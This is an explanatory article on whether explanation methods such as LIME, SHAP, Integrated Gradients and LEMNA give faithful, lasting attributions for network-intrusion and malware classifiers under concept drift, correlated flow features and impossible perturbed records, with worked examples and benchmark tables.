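# Do explanation methods work across security data, and do they keep up with changing attacks?

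## Explanation methods, security data and drift

An explanation method is a procedure for working out why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular input. Security teams want these methods because many models that sort network alerts, spot intrusions and classify malware return a verdict and a score but no reasons. The best-known methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, date from 2015 to 2017 and were first tested mostly on images and text. Applying them to security data raises the questions of whether they still describe the model correctly on network traffic, system logs and malware, and whether their explanations stay correct and useful as attackers and ordinary users change their behavior.

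A typical case comes from Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, which monitors its network with Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector that raises an alert when traffic matches a hand-written signature. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) took 60 days of the university's alerts from early 2022 and trained a neural network to sort groups of them into "important" and "irrelevant". The neural network gave one group a 100% probability of being "important". The analyst gets a list of features along with that score. SHAP's list starts from a base value of 0.02463, nominally the neural network's average output, and attributes the rise to 1.00 mainly to the internal port, the external port, the signature's ID number and SignatureIDSimilarity, which measures how often that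 signature has appeared in comparable alert groups. A feature named HttpStatusSimilarity lowers the output.

For an important alert, SignatureIDSimilarity is the only feature the researchers single out that appears in both LIME's and SHAP's lists. Its value is 0.01 or less, which means the signature is rare. LIME also credits SignatureMatchesPerDay and SCAS, a flag that a separate clustering algorithm sets to 1 for outliers. The researchers give the condition on both features as a value of 1.00 or less. They had scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so every alert meets that condition and an analyst learns nothing from it. Neither list could include the kind of attack the signature was written to detect, because the researchers removed the signature's text before training.

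### How the methods work

Both lists are attributions, which are explanations that give each input feature a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. The number always depends on a comparison with a baseline, a reference input or set of reference data that represents "feature absent" or "normal". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an event on a cause are implicitly making the same kind of comparison, with a world where the cause was absent. For a picture, a black image often works as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the other common choices, such as a row of zeros, the average input or a sample of the training data, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

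LIME builds a small imitation of the model around one input. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out, the method first breaks the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It then makes several thousand altered copies by switching random parts off, asks the model to score each copy, and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Last, it fits a linear formula $g$ to those scores by weighted regression:

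$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, $z'$ lists the parts left on in that copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ weights the copy by its closeness to $x$. The formula is kept short by a cap on the number of features, and its coefficients are the explanation. It is a surrogate model, a simple readable model that imitates a complex one, and it applies only near $x$. LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security data, fits a mixture of several linear formulas instead of one.

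SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

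In this formula, $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only those features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly $S$ comes before $i$. With nothing revealed, $v$ is the base value, and the attributions add up to the actual output minus the base value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME's regression returns these same values if its weights are changed in a specific way, which gives a version that works on any model. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is $w_i(x_i-\mathrm{E}(x_i))$, the feature's weight times its difference from its average. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so most versions approximate the values. TreeSHAP computes them exactly for ensembles of decision trees. It dominates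 industrial intrusion detection with such models, according to a review of work from 2020 to 2024 cited in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026).

Integrated Gradients works from the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature grows and then levels off, the gradient on the plateau is zero, and a method that looked only there would give the feature no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore walk in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and add up the gradients on the way:

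$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice 20 to 300 steps are enough. The attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property that its inventors call completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through a neural network from the output score to the input. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 and incoming contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The paper defines LRP by constraints like this one and leaves the exact rule open, so two versions of LRP can legitimately give different answers.

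*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes heat maps for convolutional networks, which scan an input with small filters. It takes the grids of filter responses in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and discards negative values. The heat map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and the method requires a convolutional layer.

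Integrated Gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM are white-box methods, which use the model's internals. LIME is a black-box method, which only queries the model with altered inputs. SHAP has white-box and black-box versions. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) note that a security product usually computes its predictions and explanations in the same system, so white-box access is often available.

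Two explanation methods can each follow their own rules correctly and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two feature values, the baseline is zero for both, and the input values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the feature with value 1, since it alone sets the minimum. The Shapley calculation splits the credit equally. A security analyst who sees only one of these answers would not know from it that the other exists.

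### What a security model receives

An attribution can only be as readable as the input it refers to, and security models take in several very different kinds of input.

| Data | What the model receives | What one attribution refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A grid of pixel values | A pixel or a patch |
| Ordinary table | A row of named columns, such as age or income | A column |
| Network flow | One row of statistics for a whole connection | A statistic, such as duration |
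| Raw packet bytes | A string of values from 0 to 255 | One byte position |
| System log | A sequence of event codes, one per log line | One event in its place |
| Malware feature vector | A long row of counts, flags and hashed values | A column, often without a readable name |
| Opcode sequence | A program's machine instructions in order | One instruction |

Flow records come closest to an ordinary table. The dashboard in *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of support for alert analysts, displays a flow's duration, packet counts and flag counts next to Shapley values for each of six alert classes. But a flow record is already a summary, and some of its columns are hard to interpret. *Explainable AI for Enhancing IDS Against Advanced Persistent Kill Chain* (2025) finds that the most influential feature for spotting data theft is Packet Length Std, the spread of packet sizes. An analyst then has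 to infer from that spread that someone is copying files.

Malware vectors are harder to interpret. EMBER2024, a public malware research dataset covering several file formats, represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) reduces these to ten without losing accuracy, but the remaining features have names like lib_hash_3 and char_hash_13. The first is a bucket to which a hash function assigns the names of imported libraries. Several libraries can share a bucket, so a high attribution there does not identify any one of them.

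Warnecke and colleagues tested explanation methods on a malware model that reads the raw bytecode of Android apps instead of a summary of their features. They also tested models that take an app's permissions and suspicious function calls, 135 yes-or-no properties of a PDF file, or fragments of source code. For the bytecode model, an attribution identifies exact instructions, and the analyst has to work out what the surrounding program does with them.

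### Faithful to the model, true about the attack

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, whether or not the model is right. Testing it requires no knowledge of security. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) replaces the five features an explanation ranks highest with their typical values and measures how much the model's score changes. If it hardly changes, the explanation named the wrong features. Whether those features relate to what the intruder did is a separate question of truth about the attack, and answering it requires someone to inspect the traffic, take the malware apart or investigate the machine. Stability is how similar the explanations are when the method runs again on the same input. It establishes neither faithfulness nor truth about the attack, since a method can repeat the same error every time.

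Ribeiro and colleagues give the standard example of an explanation that accurately shows a model relying on irrelevant features. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Similarly, Warnecke and colleagues found that features with no connection to security contributed strongly to predictions in all four security tasks they studied, which covered Android malware, malicious PDFs and software flaws.

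The opposite error, an explanation that looks sensible to an expert but misdescribes the model, is harder to catch because nobody questions it. For this reason, Kalakoti and colleagues scored faithfulness separately from agreement with experts, which they measured as overlap with five features that the university's analysts consider decisive. DeepLIFT, a backward-pass method related to LRP, came first on both, with a faithfulness correlation of 0.76 and an overlap score of 0.68, against 0.18 and 0.34 for Integrated Gradients. On a second faithfulness measure, monotonicity, Integrated Gradients rose to second place. The results are encouraging for DeepLIFT, but the analysts' list was the same for every alert, so overlap with it shows that an explanation resembles expert habit, not that it found the cause of a given alert.

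A bad explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and the explanation alone is not enough to tell which. Sundararajan and colleagues could not design an experiment to separate the two, so they turned to mathematical axioms. Even a faithful explanation does not establish cause. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes SHAP plots in forensic reports, with the caveat that the plots show statistical relationships and cannot prove malicious intent on their own.

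### Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in how inputs relate to labels, that makes a trained model less accurate. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), a study of phishing detectors, uses the identity $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ to separate these two sources. Some inputs may become more or less common while their labels stay the same, which changes $P(x)$. The label that goes with a given input may also change, which changes $P(y\mid x)$, and both changes can happen together. Some writers, including Ozechi, use "concept drift" only for a change in $P(y\mid x)$ and call a change in the inputs alone "data drift". Security researchers often use "concept drift" for either.

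Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, a system for detecting drifting samples, divide drift into two types that suit security better. New-class drift is the arrival of an attack type absent from training, such as a new malware family. Within-class drift is a change in the behaviour of a known type. Kalný and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, list several causes of within-class drift in malware: authors fix bugs and add functions, a new compiler or library version alters the file, or attackers pack and encrypt the code to escape detection. The compiler case is easy to overlook because the features can change while the program does exactly what it did before. Legitimate traffic drifts too. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a paper on adapting intrusion detectors, reports that even subtle changes in benign traffic can sharply increase false alarms.

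### Four ways an explanation goes stale

An explanation is stale if it was adequate when the team set up the system but now misleads because the data, the model or the attacks have changed. This can happen in four ways, and each needs a different fix.

The model may be out of date. Yang and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on ten malware families has to divide its confidence among those ten, so it can assign a sample from an eleventh to one of them with high probability. LIME or SHAP will then list the features that made the sample resemble the old family. The list may pass every test of faithfulness, but an analyst who takes it for a description of the new malware will start with the response procedures for the wrong family, and only retraining or a separate drift detector helps.

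Old baseline data distort explanations even if the model still works. Take a linear detector that adds 0.001 to its score for each packet, and a flow of 500 packets. If the reference traffic averaged 100 packets per flow, SHAP attributes 0.4 of the score to the packet count. If ordinary flows have since grown to 400 packets, a current reference would reduce that to 0.1, although the model, the flow and the score are the same. The older figure correctly compares the flow with last year's traffic, but the analyst reads it as a comparison with today's. The Tallinn example suggests how much the choice of reference data matters. Half of the 20,000 alerts in that dataset were important and the network classified nearly all the alerts correctly, so its average output over the whole set should be near 0.5. The base value was 0.02463, which suggests that SHAP was comparing against mostly irrelevant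 alerts.

Sometimes the features cannot represent the new behaviour. The supplement to *CADE* (2021) describes a realistic set-up for Android malware, in which the input vector includes only the strings, permissions and function calls that occurred in the training data. If an app abuses a function introduced later, the vector has no column for it. The model cannot use that evidence, and an explanation can only attribute the prediction to familiar features that the app happens to have. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar limit in LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can convey the reason. In both cases, someone has to change the representation, because new reference data would not help.

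Finally, explanations can produce rules and habits that become outdated. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, describes systems that turn what a model has learned about vulnerable code into readable rules for periodic scanning. Analysts form habits in a similar way, and after a hundred alerts in which the external port mattered, they look at the port first. Neither the rules nor the habits change when the attack does. Retraining fixes an outdated model but makes this problem worse, because every saved explanation then describes a model that is no longer running. Ozechi concludes that an explanation should stay tied to the model that produced it. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) makes the same point about explanations that identify an input change that would flip the verdict. These can silently stop working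 as the classifier updates, so a system that stores them has to regenerate or repair them as the model and data change.

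## What the methods assume, and where security data break it

An explanation can also mislead on the day a system goes live, before any drift, because its method makes an assumption that is untrue of security data. Most of these assumptions are not strictly true of images either, but the errors do little harm there. If the highlighted pixels spill over the edge of an orange, a viewer can still tell that the classifier relied on the orange. In program code, highlighting one wrong byte can send the analyst to the wrong instruction. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) use this comparison in *LEMNA* to argue that security needs its own explanation methods.

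### Close to a straight line

LIME's short linear formula approximates the model well only if the model is close to linear near the input. In a photograph, many patches usually each add a little evidence, so a linear approximation still finds roughly the right region.

Security models often learn conditions that matter only in combination. Suppose a detector gives a PDF a score of 1 if the file contains both JavaScript and an instruction to run it on opening, and 0 otherwise. Switching these features on and off in a malicious file that has both produces four versions, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The best linear fit, with all four versions counted equally, gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 and has an intercept of -0.25. It predicts 0.75 for the original file and 0.25 for a file with only one of the features, which the detector scores 0. The coefficients don't show the analyst that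 the detector requires both features.

Guo and colleagues ran LIME on a neural network that classified PDFs from 135 yes-or-no features. In their tests, the features LIME selected did no better than features picked at random. They attribute this to most entries in each row being zero, which makes the model's decision boundary too uneven for LIME's straight-line approximation to follow.

### Two columns with the same value

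LIME and the usual forms of SHAP vary each feature as if the others could stay fixed, but flow statistics are strongly correlated. Neighbouring pixels are too, but this matters less for images because LIME groups pixels into patches, and a heat map looks much the same if credit shifts from one pixel to the next. In a list of flow statistics, a similar shift can drop a column from the list.

Suppose a detector's output is $x_1$, and a second column, $x_2$, is an exact copy of $x_1$, as happens when flow software stores the same average packet size under two names. Both columns average 0.2 across the data and equal 1 in the input to be explained. To compute the expected output for marginal values, SHAP fills in a hidden column by drawing from the whole dataset, ignoring the column already revealed. For conditional values, it draws only from records that match the revealed column.

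| Columns revealed | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal column, revealing $x_1$ always raises the output by 0.8 and revealing $x_2$ never changes it, so the attributions are 0.8 and 0. In the conditional column, the feature revealed first also determines the value of the other, so it receives the full 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.4.

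Both answers have serious defenders. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example, with an average of one half, and object that conditional values give 0.25 to a feature the function never reads. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however those quantities are related in the outside world, so the right test is to set one input by hand and leave the others unchanged. Setting $x_2$ this way does not change the output.

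Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional rankings depends on the purpose, and they give an experiment supporting each. In the first, they trained a loan-default model and reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to correlated features that the model hardly used. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because a sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop others that matter just as much.

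Detection engineers and investigators face the same choice. An engineer who wants to know what breaks if the flow software stops filling in $x_2$ needs the values 0.8 and 0. An investigator who wants to know which properties of the traffic go with the alert has no reason to prefer either name for the packet size, and the equal values 0.4 and 0.4 reflect that. The first pair is strictly faithful to the detector, while the second describes the detector together with the traffic it sees and can credit a column that engineers deliberately left out of the model. Chen and colleagues found that conditional values credited body mass index in a mortality model that had no access to it.

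Many dependencies between columns run only one way. A port number determines the value of a column that flags ports below 1024, but the flag does not determine the port. *RelShap* (2026) works through such a case for a linear model, treating the dependent column as known whenever the column that determines it is known. This moves half of the credit that marginal values give the dependent column to the column that determines it. The port would therefore gain half the flag's credit, although the model's weights had not changed.

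Most users never consciously choose between marginal and conditional Shapley values. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP default to marginal values, which can inflate the apparent importance of correlated columns. Conditional values are hard to estimate, especially for flow records. Sundararajan and Najmi show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that if every value in the input is unique in the training data, the simplest conditional estimate gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. No other record matches on even one column, so the first feature in each ordering receives the whole attribution, and averaging over all orderings gives equal shares. In flow records, durations in microseconds and exact byte counts rarely repeat. Treating nearby values as matches avoids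 the equal shares, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions changed with how close a match had to be, and they had no principled way to choose that distance.

### What "absent" means in a flow record

Setting pixels to zero blacks out part of a photograph, much like covering it with a hand. Zero can also reasonably represent absence in security data. For the PDF classifier, it means that the file lacks the property. In other data, zero is an ordinary value. Compilers often pad the space between functions in x86 machine code with an instruction that contains four 00 bytes, so setting a byte to 00 replaces it with a value the model may recognise.

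A realistic baseline is even harder to choose for flow records. Researchers usually rescale each column to run from 0 to 1, so a zero means the smallest value in the training data, and they turn the protocol into several yes-or-no columns. An all-zero record therefore describes a connection with no protocol. The average record is also unrealistic, since it may be 80% TCP and 20% UDP. The choice of baseline can even change an attribution's sign. With the linear detector that adds 0.001 per packet, the packet count of a 50-packet flow gets +0.05 against a baseline of zero and −0.05 against an average of 100.

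El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, replaced the zero baseline for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a real training record close to the decision threshold. The explanations then show what separates a flow from a borderline one, which an analyst might well prefer. The change did not reliably improve faithfulness. For a neural network, the average faithfulness score across four intrusion datasets rose from 0.51 to 0.54 with DeepLIFT but fell from 0.57 to 0.43 with Integrated Gradients.

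### Records that no network could produce

Darkening a few pixels still leaves a picture, but changing only one of the duplicate columns makes the record impossible. When LIME switches features off at random, one of its altered copies has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. The flow software computes both columns from the same packets, so no connection, malicious or harmless, could produce that record. The training data contained nothing like it, so the model's output there is an accident of training.

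The accident is harmless for a detector that reads only $x_1$. A second detector that outputs $x_1+5(x_1-x_2)$ agrees with the first on every real record, because the two columns are always equal and the extra term is zero. LIME gives the first detector coefficients of 1 and 0, and the second 6 and −5. Marginal SHAP gives 0.8 and 0 for the first, and 4.8 and −4.0 for the second. Conditional SHAP gives 0.4 and 0.4 for both. An analyst reading LIME's output for the second detector would conclude that a high $x_2$ is strong evidence against an attack, but that is true only of records where the two columns differ, which cannot exist.

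El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove the general version. They write down the rules that a valid record must obey, such as:

- Durations and packet counts cannot be negative.
- The largest packet is at least as long as the mean, and the mean at least as long as the smallest.
- Flags that belong to TCP are zero in any other protocol.
- A stored range equals the maximum minus the minimum.

If two models give the same answers on all records that obey the rules, any explanation method that queries only such records must give both models the same explanation. A method that also queries impossible records loses this guarantee, because a single influential answer about one of them can change the explanation. Faithfulness tests that replace feature values have the same problem, since the altered record may be impossible.

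They then built versions of the methods that respect the rules and compared them with the standard ones on four public intrusion datasets, each paired with a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. In six of the 12 pairings, standard LIME picked exactly the same top features on every repeated run, while the rule-respecting LIME had an average overlap between runs of only 0.575. The two versions' faithfulness scores had opposite signs in five of the 12 pairings, including all four with neural networks, where the average fell from 0.28 for standard LIME to −0.07 for the rule-respecting version. SHAP's score hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

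This does not prove that the rules made LIME worse, because the new version changed how LIME samples as well as repairing the samples, and the faithfulness test replaced features with their averages without checking that the results were valid records. The study also did not count how many impossible records the standard methods generate. It does show that LIME's perfect repeatability depended on how it built its neighbourhood, so a team would have been wrong to take that repeatability as a sign of quality. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also acknowledge that a record can pass every check and still match no sequence of packets that a network could carry.

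People may still find the least realistic version of Shapley methods the easiest to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of these methods in high-stakes settings, analysts rated one variant the clearest. That variant draws every hidden feature separately, which produces even more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal values do.

### Convolutional networks and readable parts

Grad-CAM requires a convolutional network, a design that suits images because neighbouring pixels form shapes. Guo and colleagues point out that security models in 2018 mostly used other designs. Models for program code were often recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, and models for malware were often fully connected networks. Guo and colleagues go too far in extending this objection to backward-pass methods in general, because Integrated Gradients needs only a gradient, which recurrent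 and fully connected networks also have.

A highlighted byte, unlike a highlighted patch of fur, means little without expert knowledge. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a network correctly finds that a function starts at the byte 8b, and the explanation ranks a later byte, 04, as most important. A reverse engineer can work out that 04 is the offset in an instruction that fetches the function's first argument, and that such instructions are common at the start of a function. If the developers have also scrambled the features to hinder attackers, even an expert can't read LEMNA's output unless someone has kept the key for unscrambling them.

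### LEMNA, a method built for security

LEMNA was the first explanation method designed for security models. It keeps LIME's overall approach but relaxes two of its assumptions, linearity and independence. Guo and colleagues made it a black-box method because, they argue, security teams often use models trained by someone else and can't access the internals.

To handle curved decision boundaries, LEMNA fits a mixture of $K$ linear formulas:

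$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\beta_k x+\epsilon_k)$$

Here $y$ is the model's score for an altered copy $x$, and $\beta_k$ holds the coefficients of formula $k$. $\pi_k$ is that formula's share of the mixture, and $\epsilon_k$ is its error. Several straight pieces can fit a curve more closely than one line can.

To handle dependence, LEMNA adds a constraint called the fused lasso to each formula:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M}\left|\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}\right|\le S$$

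The sum adds up the differences between neighbouring coefficients across the $M$ features, taken in order. A small $S$ forces neighbouring features to have similar coefficients, so they gain or lose importance together. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a product review, where the constraint picks out the phrase "not worth the price" instead of only the word "not".

The fitting goes as follows:

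1. Make $N$ altered copies of the input by blanking random subsets of its features, as LIME does, and record the model's score for each.
2. Guess starting values for the shares, the coefficients and the error variance $\sigma_k^2$ of each formula.
3. Work out how likely each copy is to belong to each formula, given how well the formula predicts its score:

$$\hat z_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y_i\mid\beta_k x_i,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal N(y_i\mid\beta_l x_i,\sigma_l^2)}$$

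4. Assign the copies accordingly and update the shares and variances. Refit each formula's coefficients to its own copies under the fused-lasso constraint.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle.
6. Take the formula that best matches the model near the input, and report the features with the largest coefficients.

In step 3, $\mathcal N$ is the normal distribution's bell curve, centred on the formula's prediction. This back-and-forth procedure is a standard method called expectation maximisation. Producing an explanation took about ten seconds.

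Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on the PDF classifier, trained on a dataset of 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign files, and on models that find where functions begin in compiled programs, a basic step in reverse engineering. For the second task, they compiled 2,200 programs at four levels of compiler optimisation, O0 to O3, and trained a recurrent network for each level on sequences of up to 200 bytes. All five models were at least 98.6% accurate.

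The first test compared the model's score for each test input with the score that the fitted explanation predicted. The table gives the root mean square error, where lower is better.

| Model | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Function start, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 |
| Function start, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 |
| Function start, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 |
| Function start, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 |

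LEMNA's error is 8 to 17 times smaller on program code and about 4.5 times smaller on PDFs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test measures error only at the input being explained. A formula that ignored every feature and always returned the model's score for that input would have zero error.

The other tests probe the selected features directly. Each counts how often the model keeps the original label after a change to the input. For function starts at O0, with 25 selected bytes out of 200, the results were:

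- Blanking the selected bytes left the label unchanged in only 5.79% of cases.
- Copying them into an input of the opposite class gave that input the original label in 93.94% of cases.
- Keeping them and filling the rest at random preserved the label in 98.04% of cases.

Copying over five features flipped the label of 75% of the PDF test files. LEMNA beat both LIME and random selection in all three tests, and changing $N$, $K$ or $S$ made little difference at O0. These results are good evidence that LEMNA found bytes the networks relied on. The third test is the least informative about real use, because a program with most of its bytes randomised is the kind of impossible input El-Mahmoud and colleagues warn about.

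LEMNA also recovered rules that reverse engineers already knew, such as the three bytes that begin 95% of functions compiled at O0. Guo and colleagues then used it to correct classifier mistakes. They took each misclassified input, replaced the five most misleading features with random values, added the results to the training data and retrained. Missed malicious PDFs fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. Both sets of counts appear to come from the test files that supplied the mistakes, so the gain on new files could be smaller.

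It is harder to judge how much of LEMNA's advantage comes from its treatment of dependence. For program code, Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001. Read literally, the constraint lets no two of the 200 coefficients in a formula differ by more than 0.0001, so the ranking of bytes depends on tiny differences. For PDFs they set $S$ to 10,000, which in effect switches the constraint off. That was sensible, because the order of columns in a PDF feature vector is arbitrary and neighbours have no special connection. The column order in flow records is also arbitrary, so two copies of a packet statistic can sit 30 columns apart, and the fused lasso would not link them. LEMNA's altered copies also break the rules of valid records, as LIME's do.

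Guo and colleagues fully compared LEMNA only with LIME and random choice. They tried SHAP but dropped it because they found it slower and less accurate, and they did not test Integrated Gradients or LRP. Warnecke and colleagues later compared LEMNA with those two methods and reported less favourable results for it.

### What no attribution method can do

Some failures would remain even with a perfect baseline and only valid records. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have two properties. The first is completeness, the summing property of Integrated Gradients. The second is linearity, which means that a model that only adds up separate features gets separate explanations. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, no way of reading these attributions is guaranteed to beat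 random guessing about whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the score.

An attribution mixes what the model does near the input with what it does near the baseline, so a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score. For example, a detector's score might rise with the packet count up to 300 and then slowly fall. A flow of 500 packets would still score higher than an empty one, so its packet count would get a positive attribution, even though adding packets would lower the score. A feature the model uses can also get an attribution of zero.

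This result does not depend on correlation, and it applies more directly to some security models than to others. A neural network that reads continuous flow statistics against a zero baseline meets the conditions. The PDF classifier does not, because its 135 features are yes-or-no and the proof needs a range of values around the input. The proof as stated also excludes tree ensembles, because it requires models that can produce connected straight-line segments, and trees produce steps. The guarantee that fails is a worst-case one covering all models that share an attribution, so a particular trained detector may behave better. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods failed on average in experiments with eight standard tabular and image datasets. They propose choosing one precise question and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. In security, those queries would also have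 to be valid records.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the result most relevant to duplicate columns, which concerns rankings of features by overall importance to a model. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated and retraining can produce models that rank a pair in opposite orders, no ranking can match every model, stay the same across retraining, and put every pair of features in order. Suppose one model relies more on $x_1$ and another on $x_2$. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of them first, say $x_1$. If the ranking stays the same across models, it misdescribes the second model. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics.

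Exact copies are the extreme case. A retrained detector could output $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ without changing any verdict, yet the marginal attributions would flip from 0.8 and 0 to 0 and 0.8. Conditional attributions would stay at 0.4 each, but they would rank the two features equally. The theorem has an exception that can hide the problem. If the training software always breaks ties in favour of the earlier column, every retraining gives the same ranking, but which feature ranks first depends on the order of the columns in the file.

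For columns that are related but not identical, such as duration and packet count, the size of the effect depends on the type of model. Theory predicts that boosted trees, which build each tree on the errors of the previous ones, overweight whichever of two features they pick first by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. That factor is 5.26 at a correlation of 0.9, but the measured factor was 1.90 in simulations with trees six levels deep. Random forests, whose trees are independent, spread the credit almost evenly if there are enough trees. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but these cover public data in general, and the case studies come from fields such as lending and medicine. A security team can check its own detector by retraining it at least five times with different random seeds and seeing which pairs of features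 swap places in the ranking.

Their remedy, DASH, averages SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reports near-equal features as tied, which cut the rate of swaps below 1%. It suits a team that wants to know which statistics matter for detecting a kind of attack. It is less suitable for an analyst asking why the deployed detector raised a particular alert, because at least 24 of the averaged models are not that detector.

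## Benchmarks on several kinds of security data

Warnecke and colleagues ran six explanation methods on four detectors. Three of the methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, are black-box. The other three, Integrated Gradients, LRP and plain gradients (the gradient at the input), are white-box, meaning they use the network's internals. This let them examine two questions that Guo and colleagues' tests do not answer: how LEMNA compares with white-box methods, and whether a method that does well on one kind of security data also does well on another.

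| Detector | What it reads | Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Thousands of yes-or-no properties of an Android app | 129,013 apps | Fully connected | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | 135 yes-or-no properties of a PDF | 10,000 files | Fully connected | 99.4% |
| DAMD | An Android app's bytecode, up to about 520,000 instructions | 2,123 apps | Convolutional | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | 50 tokens of C or C++ code | 39,757 snippets | Recurrent | 90.8% |

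The researchers rebuilt these detectors from papers published in 2017 and 2018. Each network has four to six layers, and none is a transformer, the design behind current language models. The figures are now of little use for choosing a method, but later studies still use the same criteria.

### Accuracy and sparsity

The main criterion, descriptive accuracy, is a deletion test. It switches off the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest and records the score that the model $f$ still gives to its original verdict $c$:

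$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x)=f(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0)_c$$

If the explanation found the features that mattered, the score falls quickly as $k$ grows. Warnecke and colleagues set yes-or-no features to zero, replaced bytecode instructions with one that does nothing, and replaced code tokens with a vector of zeros. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Android features | PDF features | Bytecode | Source code | Average |
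|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |
| Plain gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
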